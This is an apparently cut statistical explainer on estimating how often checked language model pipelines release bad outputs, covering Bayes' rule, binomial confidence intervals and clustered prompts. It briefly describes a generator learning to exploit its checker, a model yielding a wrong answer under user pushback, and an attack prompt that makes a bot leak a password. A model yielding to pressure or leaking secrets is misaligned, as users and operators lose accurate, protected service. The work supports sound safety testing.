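# Estimating the failure rate of checked language model pipelines from limited test data

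## What a checked pipeline is and what its failure rate measures

A checked pipeline is a system in which a language model produces an output and one or more checks determine whether a user receives it. The model is called the generator, and each output it proposes is a candidate. A checker, which may be another language model, an ordinary program or a person, approves or rejects the candidate. A release rule then turns the verdicts into a decision. With a single check, the rule is to release whatever the checker approves. With several, the rule is usually that at least t of the n checks must approve. The pipeline's failure rate is the share of released outputs that are wrong or unsafe. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the pipeline needs to know this rate, but it is hard to measure because someone has to label outputs one by one and a good pipeline fails rarely.

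GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions on topics such as tax, benefits and visas, is an everyday example of a checked pipeline. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built it and announced its launch in the GOV.UK app in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). A Claude model, made by Anthropic, drafts a reply from published guidance. According to GDS's official record, *GOV.UK Chat*, another model call then screens the draft for unsuitable advice, language, tone and quality, and the user receives the reply only if it passes. The check either passes the draft or lists by number the rules it broke, according to the developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*.

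### What happens after a rejection

Pipelines differ most in what follows a rejection. GOV.UK Chat began with a reject-and-stop design, in which a user whose answer failed the check received a message saying so. *Output guardrails* (2024), the developers' record of this decision, notes the drawback that every false alarm denies a user a good answer.

A reject-and-regenerate pipeline discards a candidate that fails the check and draws new ones until one passes. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2024, revised 2026) studies this design. A repair-and-continue pipeline revises the failed candidate instead. In the loop that Amazon Web Services (AWS) documents in *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the application sends the failed response back to the model with the rules it contradicted,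 the model rewrites it, and the check runs again.

In practice, the line between regenerating and repairing is less clear. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, the manual for a general-purpose checking library, lists options to withhold the output, fix it with code, or ask the model again. The new request includes which criteria failed, so the next candidate is not an independent draw. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) explains that a generator that adapts to past verdicts can find the checker's weaknesses, and a checker that is reliable on isolated candidates can then accumulate false approvals. Calculations that treat attempts as independent apply to plain regeneration and may be too optimistic for loops with feedback.

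Most loops also need a limit on attempts. According to AWS's guidance, a loop that reaches the limit can return either a fallback message or the best response so far with a warning. The choice affects the failure rate because no check has approved the response returned with a warning.

### One set of candidates, several failure rates

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidates, 200 of them bad, and the checks release 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

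| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 760 | 20 | 780 |
| Rejected | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 candidate outputs, 200 are bad, and the checks release 780 outputs, including 20 bad ones. The failure rate is 2.6% per released output (20 in 780) and 2.0% per candidate (20 in 1,000). The checks also let through 10% of the bad candidates (20 in 200), but this rate is a poor guide to how often users receive a bad output. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) distinguishes the first and third of these rates as the chance that an approved result is wrong and the chance that a wrong result is approved.

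The failure rate per user request depends on the design. If the pipeline stops after a rejection, the 1,000 candidates correspond to 1,000 requests, of which 2.0% return a bad output and 22% return nothing. Counting missing answers as failures gives a rate of 24%. If the pipeline instead regenerates until a candidate passes, the 1,000 candidates serve 780 requests, an average of 1.28 candidates each, and the rate per request equals the rate per released output, 2.6%.

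With a limit of three attempts, the chance that all three candidates fail the checks is 0.22 cubed, or 1.1%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* proves that, for a fixed check and independent attempts, the limit does not change the error rate among approved outputs, which here stays at 2.6%. The limit does change the outcomes per request. If the pipeline sends a fallback message at the limit, 2.5% of requests end in a bad output and 1.1% in no output. If it sends the last rejected candidate instead, the share of requests that end in a bad output rises to 3.4%, because 180 of every 220 rejected candidates are bad. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) kept the last rejected candidate in their experiments for *When Does Verification Pay Off?*.

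A pipeline with a repair step also releases rewrites of rejected candidates, and these can be bad too. Suppose the pipeline rewrites the 220 rejected candidates and checks them again, and 180 rewrites pass, 9 of them still bad. It has then released 960 outputs, 29 of them bad, for a failure rate of 3.0%. Repair has given more users an answer, but the failure rate is slightly higher than it was without repair.

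Research on models that may decline to answer has standard names for the two sides of this trade-off, coverage and selective risk. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions that receive an answer and selective risk as the share of those answers that are wrong. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a framework for running research agents, reports a case where selective risk fell from 0.518 to 0.104 while coverage fell from 0.844 to 0.628. The share of all questions answered wrongly, which is selective risk times coverage, therefore fell from 44% to 6.5%.

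Published figures often mix denominators. In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS gives 90% accuracy for answers and an 88% answer rate for questions within the service's scope. If both figures described the same questions, about 79% of in-scope questions would receive an accurate answer, 9% an inaccurate one and 12% none. The answers GDS counted as inaccurate often covered only part of the question, so a report should define failure as well as state the denominator. From here on, the failure rate is per released output unless otherwise stated.

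### The share of released outputs that are bad

The 2.6% follows from three quantities. Let b be the base rate, meaning the share of candidates that are bad before any check. Let g be the probability that the checks release a good candidate, and h the probability that they release a bad one. Out of all candidates, a share bh is bad and passes, and a share (1 − b)g is good and passes. The failure rate F is the bad part of everything that passes:

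F = bh / (bh + (1 − b)g)

This is Bayes' rule, and with b = 0.2, g = 0.95 and h = 0.1 it gives 0.02 / 0.78, or 2.6%. The relation is easier to see in odds, as Aksu's *Odds Law* (2026) presents it. Before the checks, the odds that a candidate is bad are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The checks multiply those odds by h/g, which is about 0.105, to give 0.026, or 20 bad outputs for every 760 good ones. If a checker approves good and bad candidates equally often, h/g is 1 and the odds stay the same.

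F depends on the base rate as much as on the checks. If the same checks are used with a generator, or a set of users, with a base rate of 0.4, F rises to 6.6%. F also depends on the release probability of good candidates. If the checks released only 380 of the good candidates and still released 20 of the bad ones, F would be 20 in 400, or 5.0%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) states that in a pipeline that regenerates, rejected correct answers reduce throughput and not precision (the share of released outputs that are good), but the identity does not support this. Han's insistence that testers measure h on the generator's own errors is better supported, since a checker can be excellent at catching other people's mistakes and poor at catching the ones it will see in use.

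### Estimates, true rates and sampling units

The true failure rate is the share of bad outputs that the pipeline would release in the long run, under stated conditions of use. A test can only estimate this rate, and the estimate can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is how far the average estimate from many repeated tests would be from the true rate. Variance measures how much those estimates would scatter around their own average. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so a slightly biased method can be more accurate by this measure than an unbiased one whose estimates scatter widely.

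Estimates of the failure rate vary considerably between tests of the size most teams can run. If the true rate is 2.6%, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points in a test of 1,000 independent released outputs and 1.6 points in a test of 100. About one in fourteen tests of 100 outputs would contain no failures. Confidence intervals account for this random variation but not for bias, which a larger test does not reduce either.

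The word "independent" hides a further difficulty. Measurements come in layers: a tester chooses prompts, samples responses to each prompt, and runs checks on each response. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise from sampling a new answer to the same question from the noise in which questions the test happens to contain, and adds the two to get the total. Checks add one more layer. For an average approval rate measured on P prompts, with M responses spread evenly across them and R checks per response, the variance of the estimate is

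A/P + B/M + C/(M × R)

where A is the variance between prompts, B the variance between responses to the same prompt, and C the variance between repeated checks of the same response. More checks per response shrink only the last term.

Suppose the approval rate averages 18%, with illustrative values of A = 0.02, B = 0.04 and C = 0.09. Checking 50 responses to one prompt 50 times each gives 2,500 verdicts, but the resulting estimate of the average approval rate over all prompts has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Checking one response to each of 50 prompts once gives a much better estimate from only 50 verdicts, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

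*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) takes this precaution. One set of its measurements has 670 generated texts per condition but only 52 distinct prompts, and the paper calculates the intervals as if there were 52 observations, which it describes as conservative. Counting every text as independent would have made the intervals far too narrow.

### What one prompt can represent

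A test on a single prompt can represent the pipeline's behaviour on that prompt. It shows how randomness in the generator and the checkers combines, and it is a reasonable way to try out a prediction method. Watts and Sokol used one prompt for each of their two tasks. The generator had often failed on these prompts in earlier testing, so the base rates describe those prompts and not the traffic of a real service. They call the experiments a proof of concept and tell anyone with a high-stakes application to run their own.

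Extra responses to one prompt, however many, contain no information about the variance between prompts. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks that draw their problems from very few sources. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, therefore distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

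Averaging over prompts can also mislead when the pipeline retries. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from one mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

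The table above hides a similar effect. Suppose that half of its 1,000 candidates come from easy prompts and are all good, and half come from hard prompts with a base rate of 0.4. The totals are unchanged, and a pipeline that stops after a rejection still has a failure rate of 2.6%, but one that regenerates has a rate of 3.3%. The rate is higher because regenerating eventually gives every hard request an output, and 6.6% of those outputs are bad, while stopping leaves many hard requests without an output.

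### Two routes to an estimate

The direct method is to run the whole pipeline, label N released outputs and count the failures. The estimate is unbiased if the prompts resemble real use and the labels are right, and it includes the effects of retries, limits and feedback. The component method is to measure the base rate and how often the checks approve good and bad candidates, then calculate the failure rate from these. Teams can use both methods. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) describes evaluating individual components as well as the system end to end.

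Estimating the failure rate from its components is attractive partly because it relies on common events. In the worked example, 1,000 released outputs would contain about 26 failures, while 1,000 raw candidates would contain 200 bad ones. Stricter checks widen this gap because they reduce the number of failures among released outputs but not the number of bad candidates.

The component route also lets a tester compare many settings with one set of data. A designer who considers every threshold t for each number of checks n from one to ten has 55 combinations to compare. Testing each on 1,000 released outputs means labelling 55,000 outputs. The component route might use M = 50 labelled responses with R = 50 checks each and reuse those 2,500 verdicts for every combination. However, it adds an assumption about how verdicts combine, and a wrong assumption biases the result.

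Some evidence suggests that the calculation works well enough for comparisons. Lu and colleagues tested all 144 pairings of generator and checker from 12 models. They used a single round of checking to calculate how much each checker should improve each generator under unlimited regeneration, then ran the loop with up to ten attempts. The predicted and measured gains correlated, more strongly at ten attempts than at three. This correlation is better evidence for the ranking of the pairs than for the size of any one predicted gain.

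A designer sometimes needs only to know how the possible settings rank. Iyengar fitted a model of generation and checking to a small labelled pilot, typically 8 to 64 samples per task, and used it to choose how to spend a fixed computing budget. On new tasks, the choices came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best available in hindsight. Iyengar also proves that an error shared by all settings leaves their ranking intact, so the choice can be good even when the forecasts are off. But that error would still affect the predicted 2% if someone quoted it as the pipeline's failure rate. A tester can therefore calculate predictions for the whole grid, pick one setting, and spend the remaining budget on N released outputs from that setting alone.

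## Counting failures directly and putting an interval around the rate

The direct method estimates the failure rate as x/N, where x is the number of failures among N labelled outputs. Only released outputs count toward N, so a tester who labels all 1,000 candidates in the worked example has N = 780 and x = 20.

If the outputs are independent and each has the same chance p of being a failure, the number of failures x among N outputs follows the binomial distribution, with mean Np and standard deviation √(Np(1 − p)). A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for p calculated from x and N. A 95% method should give intervals that contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests, and the share it actually achieves is its coverage. The common methods give similar intervals when a test finds dozens of failures but differ when it finds only a few or none, which is the usual result with a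 good pipeline.

### The Wald interval

The usual textbook method, the Wald interval, relies on the central limit theorem. For large N, the estimate x/N varies around p roughly as a normal distribution with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N). Since p is unknown, the Wald method substitutes the estimate p̂ = x/N:

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. For 32 failures in 1,000 outputs, the estimated standard deviation is 0.56 percentage points and the interval is 2.1% to 4.3%.

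The substitution gives faulty intervals when failures are few. At x = 0 the term p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 however small the test. At the worked example's true rate of 2.6%, this happens in about one in fourteen tests of 100 outputs, and the tester would then report a rate of zero with no uncertainty. With one, two or three failures, the lower limit is negative in any test of 14 or more outputs. One failure in 100 gives −1.0% to 3.0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults in real results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions.

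### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval, which E. B. Wilson published in 1927, avoids the substitution by testing each possible rate in turn. If p were the true rate, the standard deviation of x/N would be √(p(1 − p)/N), with nothing to estimate. The score test rejects p if x/N lies more than z of these standard deviations away from it. The Wilson interval consists of all the rates that the test does not reject, which are those that satisfy

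(x/N − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/N

Multiplying by N and collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic:

(N + z²)p² − (2x + z²)p + x²/N ≤ 0

The two roots are the limits of the interval:

[x + z²/2 ± z√(x(N − x)/N + z²/4)] / (N + z²)

A test of 100 cases with no failures shows how this method differs from the Wald method. If the true rate were 3%, the standard deviation of the observed rate would be 1.71 percentage points, and an observed rate of zero would be 1.76 standard deviations too low, which is not enough to reject 3%. If the true rate were 4%, zero would be 2.04 standard deviations too low, which is enough to reject 4%. The boundary is 3.7%, so the interval is 0 to 3.7%.

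For 32 failures in 1,000, the midpoint is 33.92/1,003.84, or 3.38%. The square root is 5.65, which gives a half-width of 1.10 points and an interval of 2.3% to 4.5%. If a base rate is measured on only 50 candidates and 11 are bad, the midpoint is 24.0% and the half-width is 11.2 points, which gives an interval of 13% to 35%.

Both midpoints are higher than the observed rates of 3.2% and 22% because Wilson's formula moves the midpoint towards 50%, as if the tester had seen about two extra failures and two extra successes. This shift is large in small tests but almost disappears as the number of test cases grows.

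When failures are rare, the precision of the estimate relative to its size depends mainly on how many failures the tester finds. For x failures in N released outputs, the half-width of the 95% interval is roughly 1.96√x/N, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of the estimated rate. With 32 failures, the margin is about 35% of the estimate in each direction. Reducing it to 20% takes about 96 failures, or some 3,700 released outputs if the true rate is 2.6%.

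### The Clopper–Pearson and Beta intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly instead of a normal approximation. Its lower limit is the failure rate at which x or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would. Statistical software computes the lower limit as the 2.5% quantile of the Beta(x, N − x + 1) distribution and the upper limit as the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, N − x). An interval built this way contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, whatever that rate is.

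The Bayesian approach starts from a prior distribution for the failure rate and updates it with the test results. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the posterior is Beta(a + x, b + N − x). A uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1). The central 95% of the posterior is a credible interval, meaning that the rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it, given the prior and the test results. Confidence intervals do not support that statement, although people often read them this way.

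| Failures | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7% | 0 to 3.6% | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1 in 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 11 in 50 | 11% to 33% | 13% to 35% | 12% to 36% | 13% to 35% |
| 32 in 1,000 | 2.1% to 4.3% | 2.3% to 4.5% | 2.2% to 4.5% | 2.3% to 4.5% |

For an ordinary report of a measured rate, Wilson is a good default because it needs only a short formula and its average coverage is close to 95%. Clopper–Pearson is better when someone needs a guarantee, for example because a contract or safety rule sets a maximum failure rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call it "wastefully conservative" for most other purposes. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*,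 considers its extra width a modest drawback. With few failures, the table supports Anglin's view, because most of the extra width is at the lower end, while a decision to deploy usually depends on the upper limit, which hardly differs between the two methods.

The Beta posterior is useful when the rate feeds into another calculation, such as the expected cost of failures or the difference between two pipelines. The tester can draw values from the posterior and repeat the calculation for each. The posterior also directly gives the probability that the true rate is below a given threshold. After 32 failures in 1,000 and with a uniform prior, the probability that the rate is below 4% is about 89%.

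The choice of prior matters when failures are few. After no failures in 100 trials, the uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of 2.9%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another standard choice meant to be uninformative, and it gives 1.9%. A tester who finds no failures should therefore state the prior or use a method without one.

Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys intervals for tests of up to 40 cases and the simpler Agresti–Coull interval for larger tests. In its simplest form, this method adds two failures and two successes to the counts and applies the Wald formula. Anglin also prefers the Agresti–Coull interval for independent data. It is less suitable for very low failure rates, since no failures in 100 cases gives an upper limit of 4.6% and a lower limit below zero.

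### What a test with no failures can support

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that N independent outputs contain no failures is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the exact one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or approximately 3/N

This approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, or about −3. Finding no failures in 1,000 outputs supports a claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

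When N tests produce no failures, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is z²/(N + z²), or about 3.84/N. This is higher than the exact one-sided bound mainly because the two-sided interval is meant to leave only 2.5% of the error above its upper limit, while the one-sided bound leaves the full 5% there. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is about 3.69/N for the same reason. A one-sided Wilson limit would use z = 1.645 and give about 2.71/N, which is too low because a pipeline with that true failure rate would pass all N tests 6.7% of the time, not 5%. The exact bound is just as easy to calculate and is the better choice for a one-sided claim.

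| Claimed maximum failure rate | Exact one-sided bound | Clopper–Pearson, two-sided | Wilson, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 368 | 381 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 | 3,838 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 368,887 | 384,143 |

Each entry is the number of tests a method needs, with no failures, to support the claim at 95% confidence. The first column of counts also appears in Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a statistical audit of the adversarial tests that developers run on AI models. Kaur examined eight public test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. Seven had the 299 prompts needed to claim a failure rate below 1%, but none had the 2,995 needed for 0.1%.

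To pass such a test, a pipeline usually needs a true failure rate well below the claimed one. If its true rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of producing 299 outputs without a failure, the result needed to support the 1% claim. The chance rises to 74% at a true rate of 0.1% and reaches 90% only at about 0.035%.

A tester can allow for one failure by planning a larger test, because one failure in 473 outputs also supports a rate below 1%. But the tester has to fix N before the test starts. Suppose a tester plans to check 299 outputs but will extend the test to 473 if one fails. A pipeline with a true failure rate of 1% would pass 7.6% of the time, more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

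A run with no failures can also support an upper bound on the failure rate while giving little evidence about smaller differences. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the rate is 0.1% and that it is 0.05%. A clean run on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it should hardly change anyone's view of which is right. The same result does put the rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A developer therefore needs far more data to show that a new check halved a rate of 0.1% than to show that the rate is below 1%.

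### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 datasets at each of the sizes 3, 10, 30 and 100. They calculated intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% for each of the 80,000 datasets, then repeated the simulation five times with different random seeds.

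Nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time at N = 100 and less often at smaller sizes. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also had coverage below the nominal level. Like Wald intervals, they have zero width at x = 0, because every resample contains only successes. Wilson and uniform-prior Beta intervals were close to their nominal coverage at all four sizes, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

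The simulation favored the Beta interval because it drew true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. A Bayesian interval has exactly the right average coverage when its prior matches the distribution of the true rates. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the mismatch made the Beta intervals too wide in small tests. This problem shrank as N grew.

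For a checked pipeline, the larger difficulty is that only one in twenty of the simulated rates was below 5%. Poor coverage near zero therefore has little effect on the average. A supplementary simulation used fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, which are failure rates of 5% or more. Exact binomial calculations for N = 100 show what happens below that:

| True failure rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
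|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 90% | over 99% |
| 0.17% | 16% | 84% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 63% | 92% | 98% |
| 2% | 87% | 95% | 98% |
| 5% | 88% | 97% | 98% |

The Wald interval does badly at low failure rates because it misses the true rate whenever the test contains no failures. At a true rate of 1%, 37% of tests of 100 outputs contain no failures.

A larger test can lower the Wald interval's coverage. Brown and colleagues calculated that, for a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at N = 591, then drops to 79.2% at N = 592. The drop occurs because x can only be a whole number. With one failure, the upper Wald limit is about 2.96/N, which is just above 0.5% at N = 591 and just below it at N = 592. The intervals from all tests with exactly one failure, about 15% of the total, therefore stop covering the true rate. The same thing happens at N = 954, where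 coverage falls from 94.8% to 85.2%.

The Wilson interval has a milder version of this problem when the expected number of failures, Np, is well below one. For rare failures, the interval contains p when (x − Np)² is at most 3.84Np. With one failure (x = 1), the interval therefore misses p if Np is below 0.1765. Just below that value, only tests with no failures produce an interval that contains p, so coverage is e^(−0.1765), or 83.8%, the limit that Brown and colleagues report. Just above it, intervals from tests with one failure also contain p, and coverage jumps to about 99%. Coverage dips again to 89% near Np = 0.55 and to 92% near Np = 1.02.

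At these dips, the intervals that miss the true rate all lie above it. A pipeline with a true rate of 0.017% has about a 16% chance of at least one failure in a test of 1,000. A single failure gives a Wilson interval of 0.018% to 0.56%, which lies entirely above the true rate, so the tester concludes that the pipeline is worse than it is. The upper limit falls below the true rate much less often, in at most about 2.5% of tests over this range, as a 95% interval should allow. Low coverage near zero therefore gives little reason to distrust a Wilson upper limit, but it does mean that the lower limit shouldn't be treated as proof that a pipeline has missed a very strict target.

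Brown and colleagues correct the dips by replacing the lower limit for the smallest counts with a one-sided limit from the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial when failures are rare. For 95% confidence, the new lower limits are 0.051/N after one failure, 0.355/N after two and 0.818/N after three. With one failure in 1,000, the lower limit falls from 0.018% to 0.005%.

The coverage of the uniform-prior Beta interval dips further, to about 78% when the expected number of failures is just under 0.24. Because the interval has equal tails, it excludes a rate of zero even after a test with no failures, so it almost never contains the true rate when the expected number of failures is below about 0.025. A one-sided upper bound avoids this problem.

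Recent studies can miss this behaviour because they do not cover failure rates close enough to zero. Anglin's simulations of independent data stop at a success rate of 95%, which is a failure rate of 5%. Kahouadji's *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) maps coverage for sample sizes up to 1,000, but only down to a rate of 1%. In any test with 18 or more cases, the deepest dip in the Wilson interval's coverage occurs below that rate. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson intervals for testing agents that operate computers and describes their coverage as near-nominal even for three trials and rates near 0 or 1. This is a fair description of average coverage, but not of coverage at every rate.

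### Outputs that share a prompt

All these intervals assume independent outputs. Outputs from the same prompt usually are not independent, and this clustering means that N outputs give less information about the failure rate than N independent ones would.

Suppose a tester collects 20 released outputs for each of 50 prompts and finds 32 failures in the 1,000 outputs, eight from each of four prompts. The clustered standard error accounts for this concentration of failures. To calculate it, the tester subtracts the expected number of failures from the observed number for each prompt and squares the difference. The tester then adds the squares, divides the sum by N², where N is the total number of outputs, and takes the square root.

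At the overall rate of 3.2%, each prompt should have 0.64 failures. The four bad prompts each exceed that by 7.36, and the other 46 each fall short by 0.64. The squares of these 50 differences add up to 235.5, so the standard error is 1.53 percentage points. The ordinary formula gives 0.56 points because it ignores which prompts the failures came from.

The ratio of the two variances is the design effect, which is 7.6 here. When every prompt has m outputs and any two outputs from the same prompt have correlation ρ, the design effect is

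1 + (m − 1)ρ

Each output shares its prompt with m − 1 others, and each pair adds a covariance of ρ times the variance of a single output. In the example, m is 20 and ρ is about 0.35. Dividing N by the design effect gives the effective sample size, about 132. Using this in the Wilson formula with the same observed rate widens the interval from 2.3%–4.5% to 1.3%–7.8%.

Measurements on language models often have design effects of this size or larger. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individuals in their answers, collected 20 replies per prompt and found a correlation of 0.258 between replies to the same prompt. Its 2,400 replies were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, derives about 45 questions from each underlying rule. Correlations near 0.9 between questions from the same rule produced a design effect of about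 40, which increased the half-width of a typical interval from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

More outputs per prompt bring diminishing returns. As m increases, the effective number of outputs from one prompt approaches 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.35 limits each prompt to the equivalent of about three independent outputs. The same limit applies to repeated checks of one response. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times on one benchmark, and the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

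It is therefore usually better to add prompts. Anglin considers 400 labelled texts with a success rate of 90% and a correlation of 0.1. The 95% interval has a half-width of 4.3 points with 10 texts from each person and 9.3 points with 50. The equivalent for a pipeline is to release and label one output for each of many prompts, although prompts written from the same template can still form clusters.

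Ignoring clusters can greatly reduce coverage. Anglin simulated tests with 5 to 50 people, about 30 texts from each, and a true success rate of 90%. Agresti–Coull intervals that treated the texts as independent contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. Using the effective sample size corrected most of this, but tests with few people needed a further adjustment. Anglin multiplies the effective sample size by (z/t)², where t is the corresponding value from Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of people minus one. With 20 people, this raised coverage from 93.0% to 94.7%.

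Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that Wald intervals were too narrow in small tests, even with the clustered standard errors that Miller recommended for language model evaluations in 2024. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster had the right coverage, and they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian alternative. Anglin's adjusted Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals now provide one, but Anglin tested them on clustered data only at a failure rate of 10%, so their coverage at the much lower rates of a good pipeline is uncertain.

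Kaur objects to putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, because that interval is exact only for a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own failure rate drawn from a Beta distribution. The difference matters most when there are no failures. Suppose 50 prompts with 20 outputs each produce no failures, and the correlation between outputs from the same prompt is 0.1. The beta-binomial model gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.55%, while the Clopper–Pearson formula with the effective sample size gives about 0.9%. Treating all 1,000 outputs as independent gives 0.3%, which is too optimistic.

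A tester cannot estimate the correlation ρ from a test with no failures, because every output has the same result. They have to take ρ from earlier tests or assume a cautious value. In the worst case, all outputs from a prompt succeed or fail together. The 1,000 outputs then count as 50 independent outputs, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%.

The correction also depends on whether the tester is comparing pipelines or measuring just one. If two pipelines answer the same prompts, each prompt's difficulty affects both and partly cancels out of the difference between them. *Who Gets Named* therefore compares models within each prompt and does not widen the intervals for those comparisons by the design effect, because widening them would be a correction in the wrong direction. Nothing cancels in the failure rate of a single pipeline, so there the study resamples whole prompts. Resampling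 individual replies made its intervals about a third too narrow.

Published results sometimes lack the information needed for any correction. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, which reports harmful responses for 4 of 328 prompts. The exact 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the rate per response is more relevant to users because they receive individual responses. If a prompt counted as harmful when at least one of its five responses was, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. To calculate an interval for the rate per response, a reader would need the number of harmful responses and how they were spread across the prompts.

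## Predicting the failure rate from average approval rates

The component method needs a rule that turns measured approval rates into a predicted failure rate. The simplest rule is the average-rate estimator, which assigns one approval rate to all good responses and another to all bad responses. Watts and Sokol call it Estimator 1 and use it to decide how many checks to run on each candidate and how many approvals to require. Their reject-and-regenerate pipeline, Repeated Checking with Regeneration, shows each candidate to n identical checkers, which can disagree because their outputs are partly random.

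### The two tasks and the calibration data

In the first task, GPT-4o-mini solves a short algebra problem whose answer is 7 and almost always gets it right. A scripted user then objects that the answer is probably 5 and asks the model to reconsider. The model's final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. The checker, also GPT-4o-mini, sees the problem and the final answer but not the user's objection.

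In the second task, GPT-3.5-turbo plays a customer service bot that has an employee password and instructions never to reveal anything about it. One attack prompt made the bot leak the password in 11 of 50 trials. The checker reads the attack and the reply, reasons about whether the reply is acceptable, and gives a verdict. A second model call reduces that verdict to yes or no, and the two calls count as one check.

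Watts and Sokol ran 50 checks on every response and counted the approvals:

| | Maths task | Password task |
|---|---|---|
| Responses sampled (M) | 100 | 50 |
| Bad responses | 62 | 11 |
| Approvals of good responses | 1,386 of 1,900 (72.9%) | 1,858 of 1,950 (95.3%) |
| Approvals of bad responses | 640 of 3,100 (20.6%) | 101 of 550 (18.4%) |
| Cost of one check, relative to one response | 0.293 | 1.41 |

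The checkers approve bad responses about equally often in the two tasks, but the maths checker rejects more than a quarter of the correct answers. A check takes little compute in the maths task, but in the password task it takes more than generating the response. These differences lead to different choices of n and t.

### From approval rates to a failure rate

Let α be the average approval rate of good responses and β that of bad responses. As before, b is the base rate, n the number of checks per candidate and t the number of approvals needed for release. If every good response has approval rate α and the checks are independent, the number of approvals it receives follows the binomial distribution. The probability g that the checks release a good response, and the probability h that they release a bad one, are then

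g = Σ (n choose i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

h = Σ (n choose i) βⁱ (1 − β)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where both sums run from i = t to i = n, and (n choose i) is the number of ways to pick which i of the n checkers approve. The failure rate follows from Bayes' rule, as in the first section:

F = bh / (bh + (1 − b)g)

The denominator is the share of candidates that the checks release, so its inverse is the average number of candidates per released output. If w is the cost of one check relative to the cost of one response, each candidate costs 1 + nw, and the average cost of a released output is

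Cost = (1 + nw) / (bh + (1 − b)g)

measured in multiples of what a response costs without any checks.

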